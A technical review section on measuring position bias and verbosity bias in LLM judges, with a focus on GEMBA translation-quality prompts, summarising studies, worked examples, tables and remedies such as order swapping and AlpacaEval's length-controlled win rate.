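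*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure for agreement between GPT-4 and human raters. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, on subjects from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 and people with relevant expertise each compared pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

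Readers often quote the 85% without mentioning that it excludes ties, which removes the close calls, where agreement is hardest. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade each answer separately, as GEMBA does, and derived the preference from the two grades. Agreement was again 85% without ties, but dropped to 60% with them. As in translation, a judge that scores one text at a time can't rank two texts to which it gives the same grade.

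Chat answers from 2023 also varied widely in quality, and some pairs compared a weak model's answer with a strong model's. In the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, newer models still agreed with people far less on MT-Bench's open-ended answers than on how similar two sentences were.

*LLMs Instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such results generalise. It introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings, and ran 11 models on it. Every model's agreement with people varied greatly across datasets, depending on the property being evaluated, whether the raters were experts, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A model that agrees with people about translations may therefore agree with them much less on another task, even with the same scale.

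## Testing for position bias

The order in which a pairwise judge reads two texts shouldn't affect which one wins. To check for position bias, the tester has the judge compare each pair twice, once with each text first, and counts how often the winner changes.

### Telling a preference from noise

A changed verdict doesn't prove position bias, because a judge may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the changes that repetition alone produces:

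$$\text{excess} = \text{share changed by swapping} - \text{share changed by repeating}$$

Suppose three judges each compare 100 pairs of translations from two equally good systems, A and B. They see each pair in both orders and must pick a winner each time. Each judge picks the same translation in both orders for 70 pairs, choosing A's in 35 and B's in 35, and changes its pick when the order is reversed for the other 30.

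| | Biased judge | Noisy judge | Order-sensitive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by swapping | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First translation wins both times | 27 | 16 | 15 |
| Second translation wins both times | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Verdicts changed by repeating | 4 | 29 | 0 |
| Excess | 26 | 1 | 30 |
| A's wins if always first | 62 | 51 | 50 |
| A's wins if always second | 38 | 49 | 50 |

The biased judge is stable when a request is repeated, but in 27 of the 30 verdicts that change when the order is swapped, it picks whichever translation comes first. If position made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 120,000 tests. The noisy judge changes almost as many verdicts on a repeat as on a swap, so order explains almost none of the changes. The order-sensitive judge gives identical verdicts on a repeat and changes 30 on a swap, but those changes favor neither position.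 A test therefore needs to measure both how many more verdicts change on a swap than on a repeat and which position the changes favor. This takes three requests per pair: the original, a repeat and a swap.

The better text should also come first in half of the pairs. Lukassen and colleagues took their questions from the bias tests in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), where the better answer always came first. They shuffled the order because a judge that always picked the first answer would otherwise have looked perfectly accurate.

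### The experiments of 2023

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice. This gave them 80 pairs of very similar answers, which three models then compared in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
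| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 changed its verdict on 28 pairs when the answers were swapped, and 24 of those changes favoured the first answer. Claude-v1's bias was partly towards the name "Assistant A". When the prompt no longer used that name for the first answer, the model's consistency rose to 56.2%, and most of the remaining changes favoured the second answer.

This was a hard test, since even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of other models, it was consistent on 67.5% of pairs against Claude-v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% for mathematics and coding to 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the training data or from the way these models read text from left to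 right, but they didn't test either explanation.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that changing only the order of the answers could change which model won. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, acting as judges, compared Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT or Alpaca-13B. Vicuna-13B is an open chatbot, and Alpaca-13B is a weaker open model. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect its judgment.

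| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's answers beat ChatGPT's on 66 questions when they were shown second and on 2 when they were shown first. The order affected GPT-4's judgments less, but GPT-4 still gave Vicuna 41 wins in one order and 19 in the other.

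ChatGPT favoured the second answer in this experiment, while GPT-3.5, the model behind it, favoured the first in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the prompt or the answers as well as on the model, so subtracting a fixed bonus from the first answer's score would not be a safe correction.

### Fifteen judges and the quality gap

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 LLM judges in more than 150,000 evaluations on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark for software development. They first ruled out noise by repeating evaluations three times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each returned their most frequent verdict at least 95% of the time.

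On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the same winner in both orders on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57%. Shi and colleagues also measured which position each judge favoured, on a scale from −1 (every verdict changes with the order and favours the first answer) to 1 (every verdict changes and favours the second). A change from a tie to a win for the first answer counts as favouring the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, so a judge with almost no preference for either position on one task can still favour one on another.

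The main finding is that judges are less consistent when two answers are close in quality. We would expect this if position bias works like a small bonus. Suppose a judge adds five points to whichever translation comes first. "The dog ran outside" and "The dog dashed out" are equally good, so whichever comes first wins. "The dog stayed inside" is more than five points worse, so it loses to either of them in both orders.

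The evidence from Shi and colleagues is weaker than it looks, however, because they estimate the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts. With two candidates, their formula reduces to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|W - L|}{2n}$$

where W and L are the numbers of pairs that a model wins and loses in both orders, and n is the number of all pairs. W and L together can't exceed the number of consistent pairs, so the gap can't exceed half the consistency. If a judge is consistent on 40% of a model's pairs, the gap is at most 0.20, however good or bad the answers are. Part of the relationship follows from the definition.

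*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoids this problem by using human ratings to measure the gap between the texts in each pair. Six small models compared 200 reading texts for how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays for quality. The table shows how consistent the models were on the quarter of pairs that people rated closest together and the quarter they rated furthest apart.

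| Judge and texts | Consistency, closest pairs | Consistency, furthest pairs | Changes favouring the first text | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, reading texts | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 62% | 84% | 3% | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reading texts | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 12B, reading texts | 57% | 96% | 99% | 0.830 |
| Gemma 3 4B, reading texts | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.676 |

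All six judges were more consistent on the pairs that were furthest apart, for both kinds of text. This confirms the finding without relying on the circular definition. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text when comparing reading texts and the second when comparing essays.

Gemma 3 4B changed 78% of its verdicts on the reading texts but ranked them almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which changed 22%. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each text a strength θ and assumes that text i beats text j with probability

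$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

When two texts differ by 0.1, the higher-ranked one has a 52% probability of winning, so either verdict is almost equally compatible with the ranking. When they differ by 3, the probability is 95%, and a wrong verdict is strong evidence against the right order. Mistakes on close pairs therefore have little effect on a ranking of 200 very different texts. They matter more when choosing between two good translation systems, because most of the pairs are close.

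### Translation pairs

Translation is a partial exception to the pattern. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, compare translations into Chinese without a reference. The models decided separately which translation was more faithful, which was more fluent and which was closer in style. About a third of the English–Chinese verdicts changed with the order of the translations.

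The judges weren't systematically less consistent on difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues called a pair easy if all three human annotators agreed on it and difficult if only two did. All three can agree that one translation is slightly better, so an easy pair can still have a small quality gap. The result doesn't refute the link between consistency and the quality gap, but it means human disagreement is a poor guide to which translation pairs need swapping.

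Combining the three verdicts helped. With DeepSeek-R1, swapping the order left the overall winner unchanged on 76.5% of pairs, and agreement with the annotators went from 65.3% to 65.9%.

### Judges of 2026

Position bias has become small in several recent judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 439 questions. For these judges, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the comparison in the same order. The difference was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges in the test.

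Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight had the bias, with an excess of up to 24 in 100, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had no such bias when used as an ordinary judge.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench pairs and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4o, at 4.5, was less biased than the newer GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had biases above 10 points even though they almost always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated. This measure misses verdict changes that cancel out, so the order-sensitive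 judge in the example would score zero.

An easy test can also hide the bias. In *Judging the Judges*, a different study from the one by Shi and colleagues, Soumik (2026) called position bias negligible after testing five judges on pairs of identical answers. Their bias was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer. But Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that judges rated identical answers as ties, while GPT-4 still changed its verdict on 35% of pairs whose answers were only similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed Soumik's test but was among the most biased judges in the study by Norman and colleagues.

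Position bias also varies by task in newer judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. On pairs of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counts 908 cases in which swapping the order affected the model's verdict. In 794 of them, the model favoured whichever summary came second in both orders, and in just one it favoured whichever came first. A judge that shows little position bias on a chatbot benchmark may therefore still show it on translations.

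### What carries over to GEMBA

GEMBA's scalar and star prompts show one candidate at a time, so there is no candidate order to swap, and none of these rates applies to them. The versions with a reference contain a second translation, but it has its own label and appears in the same place for every system. Lukassen and colleagues say they did not test judges that score single answers.

#### The order of rating options

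Kocmi and Federmann tested eight prompt versions, but none reverses the worst-to-best order of the ratings, so their results can't show whether that order matters.

There is little other evidence. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) cites Shi and colleagues and one other study for the finding that prompt order and scale wording alter scores. But Shi and colleagues reordered the candidate answers, not the rating options. Lukassen and colleagues mention earlier work on option order in typed decision models, but the rates they quote are for swapped answers.

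A user can test for position bias by scoring a sample again with the list of ratings reversed, so that five stars comes first. If the reversed list raises system A's average from 4.2 to 4.4 and system B's from 4.1 to 4.3, the ranking stays the same. If A rises only to 4.25 and B to 4.3, the ranking depends on the order of the list.

#### Place in a batch

A GEMBA request contains only one segment, but position starts to matter if a user puts twenty segments into one prompt to save money. The nearest evidence is in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), which found anchoring effects when a judge rated several attributes of a summary together, with earlier ratings pulling later ones towards them.

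Those ratings were all of the same text, so they don't show how strongly one translation's score would affect the next. They are still a reason to score segments separately, or at least to shuffle each batch. If system A's translations always came before system B's, any effect of position would appear as a difference between the systems' scores.

#### Several candidates in one prompt

Asking for scores instead of a winner doesn't remove order effects if the judge sees the candidates together. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 give two scores in one reply, its consistency fell from 65.0% to 51.2%, and nearly all the inconsistent results favoured the first answer.

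Judges are even less consistent on longer lists. Shi and colleagues had judges choose the best of three answers and rotated the list so that each answer appeared once in every position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same winner in all three orders on 67% of lists, GPT-4o on 68% and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 34%, compared with 82%, 76% and 70% for pairs. The test is also stricter for lists, since a judge that guessed would be consistent on half of all pairs but only a ninth of the lists. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking directly for a ranked list produced the most position bias of the list methods.

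Position bias matters for translation because judges now sometimes score competing systems together. In *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 score all candidate translations relative to each other. Agreement with human raters improved only when the model first evaluated the candidates and then refined its evaluation. Such a metric needs a rotation test before anyone trusts its scores for closely matched systems.

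### Remedies and their costs

The number of requests each remedy needs depends on the number of systems. The table gives this number for one segment translated by 13 systems.

| Method | Requests | Effect of candidate order |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, random order | 78 | Averages out over many pairs |
| Pairwise, both orders | 156 | Split verdicts become ties |
| GEMBA, one candidate at a time | 13 | None, but more tied scores |

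Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments. With the biased judge from the example, each of the 30 order-dependent verdicts then has an equal chance of going to either system, so system A can expect 50 wins, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, instead of the 62 or 38 it would get with a fixed order. That is good enough for ranking systems on a large test set, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

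The cautious method is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a tie when the verdicts differ, as Zheng and colleagues did for their main results. This takes twice as many judgments and leaves the 30 doubtful pairs without a winner. When the judge returns scores, averaging them across the two orders keeps more information. If translation A scores 9 when shown first and 7 when shown second, and B scores 8 when shown first and 6 when shown second, the two verdicts contradict each other, but A wins on average by 8 to 7.

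Wang and colleagues tested this kind of averaging against their own annotations. GPT-4 matched 60.9% of these when it scored each pair six times in one random order and 62.5% when it scored each pair three times in each order, a difference of about one question in 80 at the same cost. Most of the improvement over the original 52.7% came from having GPT-4 explain its judgment before scoring and from repeating the scores. But explanations don't reliably reduce position bias. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, leaving out the written reasoning reduced the number of extreme cases of position bias in pairwise judging.

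In the test by Zheng and colleagues, adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but each request cost about four times as much and agreement with people stayed about the same. For most purposes, a second request with the answers swapped is cheaper and easier to interpret.

Scoring one candidate at a time avoids position bias but brings back tied scores. With two systems, GEMBA and a pairwise judge run in both orders each need two requests per segment. If swapping the order of the user's own translations rarely changes the judge's verdict, the pairwise judge is the better choice for separating two close systems. With 13 systems, comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve times as many requests as GEMBA, so pointwise scoring is more practical for ranking them.

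## Testing for verbosity bias and other effects of length

A judge has verbosity bias if it scores a longer text higher than a shorter one even though the longer text is no better. Judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, but a longer answer may deserve its score because it contains more of what the reader wanted to know. A test for verbosity bias therefore has to change a text's length without changing its quality.

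The tester makes a padded version and a tightened version of each text, both with the same content as the original. A judge without length bias scores all three about the same. It also helps to cut real content from some texts and check that their scores fall, because otherwise a judge that gave every text a 95 would pass the test.

### Padded chat answers

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything, and inserted the rephrased copy before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 2.

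Repeating a list is a crude form of padding, so GPT-4's result doesn't show that it resists subtler kinds. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices between two answers with people's choices and found that GPT-4 preferred the longer answer more than people did. People like longer answers too, so the comparison is needed to tell whether GPT-4 favors length more than they do. High agreement with human raters can't rule out verbosity bias, because GPT-4 and the raters may share it.

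Soumik tested newer judges on 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length. The verbosity score below is the share of padded pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Verbosity score | Preferred the complete answer |
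|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | at least 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

Three of the five judges favoured padded answers, although all five could recognise a complete answer. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise version, but its result of −0.12 represents a difference of only six pairs.

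The order of the answers may have affected these scores, because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs. A judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36. Position alone can't explain the results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's, since Norman and colleagues found that model to have a strong position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may have chosen the longer answers for the style of the added text rather than its length.

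Padding should also keep the formatting of the original. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose (scores from +0.40 to +0.76). If the padded version also gains a bulleted list, the test measures the effects of length and formatting together.

### Padding and single scores

These chat tests all asked the judge to compare two answers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) tested a judge that scores one text at a time, which is closer to how GEMBA works. GPT-4o read a machine-learning paper and one peer review of it, then scored the review from 0 to 10. The researchers altered the reviews of 300 papers in several ways and measured the change in the average score, in standard deviations.

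| Change to the review | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Empty introductory sentences added to every section | +0.105 |
| Every second sentence deleted | −1.290 |
| Every second sentence replaced with filler | −0.417 |
| Whole review replaced with one written from the abstract alone | +0.715 |

The introductory sentences, such as an announcement that the section would discuss strengths and weaknesses, were mostly the same for every review. The padding also included a short generated summary of the reviewer's main points, which might make a review slightly easier to read, so some of the increase may not be bias.

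GPT-4o was told to write filler that added nothing significant, yet the filler undid about two-thirds of the loss from deleting the sentences. Part of that recovery is reasonable, because a review with half its sentences missing is hard to follow. But the last row suggests that the judge also gave reviews higher scores for looking thorough. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the reviews in that row without seeing the papers, and they scored higher than the human reviews they replaced.

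A bias of 0.1 standard deviations barely affects a single score but is enough to change a ranking of systems. If two equally good systems are each scored on 2,000 independent segments, and one scores 0.1 standard deviations higher because it is wordier, that system would lead by more than three standard errors.

### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions for chatbots. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of a model's answers with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers randomised the order of the answers but didn't control for length, because human raters also preferred longer answers.

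Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the AlpacaEval benchmark was easy to game. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. When they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It models the judge's preference as

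$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{SD}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term is the general difference between model m and baseline b. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is, in standard deviations of that difference, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so a hundred extra words count for less in an answer that is already far too long. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions suit the baseline better than others. The calculation has four steps:

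1. Collect the judge's preferences for many models on all 805 instructions.
2. Fit the regression to all the models together to estimate the difficulty γ of each instruction.
3. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other terms separately for each model. Adding a new model then doesn't change anyone else's score.
4. Remove the length term, recalculate the probability for each instruction and take the average.

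Suppose the model term is −0.4, meaning the model is somewhat worse than the baseline, and φ is 0.8. Here is the correction for three instructions, with invented numbers.

| Extra length (SD) | Length term | Instruction term | Win probability | With length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | +0.3 | 62% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.77 | −0.3 | 52% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | | 51% | 40% |

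The model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer, and it loses clearly once that advantage is removed. On the real leaderboard, the same correction lowered the score of Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model tuned with a preference model, from 34.9% to 30.0%. It raised the score of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, from 29.0% to 40.4%, putting it ahead of the Snorkel model.

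The corrected ranking is also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Over 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good support for the method, but not overwhelming, because a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07.

The correction doesn't completely remove the effect of length. The baseline model's win rate still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, depending on whether the prompt asked for short or long answers. Dubois and colleagues report that the typical variation between such prompts, relative to the win rate, fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, the improvement is much less consistent across models. The gap between concise and verbose answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it grew from 5.4 to 6.2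 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a model prompted to be brief can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

### Longer passages to translate

A chatbot can answer the same question at many lengths, but a translation has to convey what the source says and no more. If a system translates "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" as "The dog ran outside, as dogs often do", the extra words are an error, and a judge is right to lower the score. A test for verbosity bias therefore needs wordier translations that add no meaning. A separate question is whether a judge scores a long passage differently from a short one when both are translated equally well.

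Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied both questions with reference-free metrics in ten languages. To test the effect of passage length, they took the first five segments of each document and their professionally revised translations, and joined them one by one into longer passages. They treated the revised translations as free of errors, so the score should have stayed the same from one segment to five, but it fell for all six metrics in every language.

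| Metric | Fall from one segment to five, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| AutoMQM, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 to 9.3 |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 5.4 to 13.5 |

AutoMQM has a language model list errors and adds up the penalties, much like GEMBA-MQM. On this scale, the penalty is 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one.

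If the translations contained errors, those errors could explain part of the fall. Zhang and colleagues consider the drops far too large to come from occasional small flaws, but even the standard German reference for WMT 2022 lost 0.64 MQM points per segment. At that rate, adding four segments would lower the score by about 10 points on the 100-point scale, more than most of the drops. The revised translations are probably better than that reference, but we can't tell how much better without an MQM annotation of the passages.

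The evidence of a length bias is stronger for MetricX-24. Its training data contain few long translations without errors, so it seems to have learned to associate length with errors. Larger versions did no better, but training the model to predict errors per unit of length reduced the bias. This explanation doesn't apply to GEMBA, which has no such training data.

### A GEMBA prompt on whole documents

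In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) used a version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt to evaluate translations from WMT 2024. They ran it on single segments (103 tokens on average, including the source), whole documents (507 tokens) and groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The judges found fewer errors in a document than in the same document split into segments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error list for a whole document came to about 300 tokens, but its lists for the separate segments added up to about 1,000. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked systems less accurately as the texts got longer.

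This finding and that of Zhang and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict because missed errors make a score too high. A judge has more chances to mark an error that isn't there when a text is long and clean, and it stops listing errors too early when a text is long and bad. Good translations then score too low and bad ones too high, which would make systems harder to tell apart.

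Domhan and Zhu also had the judge add a score from 0 to 100 after listing the errors. The scale closely follows GEMBA-SQM's, with the two middle descriptions at 33 and 66. The added score didn't improve the ranking on long texts. Giving the judge examples as long as the text under test helped only slightly.

*Focus sentence prompting* worked better. The judge is given the whole document but scores only one sentence of the translation per request. This kept the number of errors it found much steadier, and the method worked well with the 0–100 score. A document with 20 sentences needs 20 requests, though providers can charge less for the repeated part of the prompt. One weakness is that skipping a whole sentence doesn't lower the score, because there is no translated sentence to score.

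The original GEMBA largely avoids the problem because it scores short segments one at a time, but the problem becomes relevant again with the multi-sentence segments in recent WMT tests. When all systems translate the same segments, a penalty that depends only on source length lowers their scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. But the penalty distorts comparisons between test sets, and it makes a fixed threshold, such as accepting everything above 85, stricter for paragraphs than for sentences.

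### Longer translations of the same text

A bias toward longer or shorter wording doesn't cancel out in this way, because some systems are wordier than others. To test for it, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations of passages with at least 200 tokens. They paired a shorter version with a longer one and kept only the 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators independently rated as equal in quality. A metric without such a bias should choose the shorter version half the time.

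| Metric | Chose the shorter version, from English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| AutoMQM, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The trained metrics tended to favour shorter translations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer ones in nearly every language. On the scale used for the chat test, its preference over all pairs was +0.17, compared with +0.24 in the chat test itself. AutoMQM scores one translation at a time, so the order of the candidates can't have caused this preference. The neutral results for the two small models are less certain, because formatting errors in many of their replies left only 731 pairs for Llama and 940 for Qwen, and these were shorter than average.

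### Translators that add notes

Language models sometimes return more than a translation. Asked to translate "Der Hund ist rausgerannt", a model might write "The dog ran outside", offer "The dog dashed out" as an alternative and explain the difference. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, looked for this behaviour in eight models' WMT 2024 translations across eight language pairs. They also counted refusals to translate.

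GPT-4 and Aya 23 were almost never verbose, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was verbose most often. The most common form of verbosity was refusing to translate, mainly when the text seemed harmful or copyrighted, or when the input was something like web links or emojis. Models added alternatives and notes mostly when the source was short and lacked context, and 83% of these outputs offered several translations.

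These outputs lowered some systems' rankings. Briakou and colleagues removed every source segment on which any of the models had behaved this way, less than 13% of the data in each language. This put Gemini 1.5 Pro in the top group by MetricX-23 score for six of the eight language pairs, up from two. Human raters had also penalised it for these outputs. Without these segments, its MQM penalty for German fell from 2.20 points per segment to 1.36, while GPT-4's hardly changed, from 1.58 to 1.59, so the removed segments weren't simply harder to translate.

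Whether the penalty is unfair depends on how the output is used. Someone chatting with the model may welcome two alternatives, but a program that inserts the reply into a web page needs one translation. The human raters had no rule for these outputs and labelled them variously as additions, omissions or non-translations, with penalties from 5 to 25 points.

The GEMBA prompts have no rule for notes either, and the study didn't test translations with notes. The easiest solution is to prevent them, and Briakou and colleagues found that telling the translator to output only the translation worked quite well. Refusals have to be counted separately, since no instruction to the judge can turn them into translations.

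### Empty and wrong-language output

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), a set of difficult cases for the WMT 2025 metrics task, includes the shortest possible translation, an empty one. One test pairs Japanese sources with empty Chinese translations, and another pairs an empty source with Chinese text. Each test has 40 items, from single punctuation marks to full segments.

Several metrics gave these failures respectable scores. MetricX-25 scored empty translations around the middle of its usual range. When the source was empty, two reference-free metrics, Polycand-2 and UvA-MT, gave higher scores to longer strings, although all the text was invented. The metric most similar to GEMBA in the test was mr7.2.1, which prompts Gemma 3 27B without a reference. It gave the lowest score to everything with an empty source and to most empty translations, but it scored a few empty translations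 of full segments in the top half of its range.

Another test used a task that called for Chinese. It compared a text in English with one that mixed English and Chinese and so at least contained some of the right language.

| Metric | Preferred the mixture | Preferred the English text |
|---|---|---|
| mr7.2.1 | 18 | 0 |
| Polycand-2 | 17 | 1 |
| MetricX-25 | 2 | 16 |
| COMETKiwi | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT | 1 | 17 |

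Knowles and colleagues warn against broad conclusions from such small samples, and the tests included no GEMBA metric. The failures are easy to prevent, however, because a program can give every empty translation a 0 and check the language of the rest before the judge scores them.

### Testing GEMBA itself

Of these studies, only Domhan and Zhu's used a GEMBA prompt, a variant of GEMBA-MQM. Zheng, Saito, Dubois, Soumik and their colleagues drew their evidence from pairwise judging of chatbot answers. None of the studies tested verbosity bias in GEMBA-DA, GEMBA-SQM or GEMBA-stars, so anyone who relies on those scores has to test for it themselves.

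A good test would follow the design of Zhang and colleagues, with a longer and a shorter translation of each of 200 segments. Bilingual readers would discard the pairs that differ in quality, and GPT-4 would score each remaining translation in a separate request. If the longer versions scored 1.5 points higher on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error would be 8/√200, or about 0.57, so the bias would probably be real. It would matter when the systems being compared differ in wordiness and their scores are only a point or two apart.

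### Remedies and their limits

There is little reason to rely on telling the judge to ignore length, though the instruction is easy to add. Similar instructions about order didn't stop position bias in experiments by Wang and colleagues. Soumik tried several strategies, including a detailed rubric, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers, and none reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. Repeating the padding test with the instruction added would show whether it helps.

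One could adapt a regression like AlpacaEval's to GEMBA by predicting each score from the system, the segment and the relative length of the translation. But length is often related to translation quality. A system that leaves out clauses produces shorter text and deserves lower scores, but the regression may attribute the low scores to length and adjust them upward.

Dubois and colleagues showed that correcting for length can inflate the win rate of truncated answers. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but correcting for length raised it to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A GEMBA user should therefore look for omissions before correcting for length.

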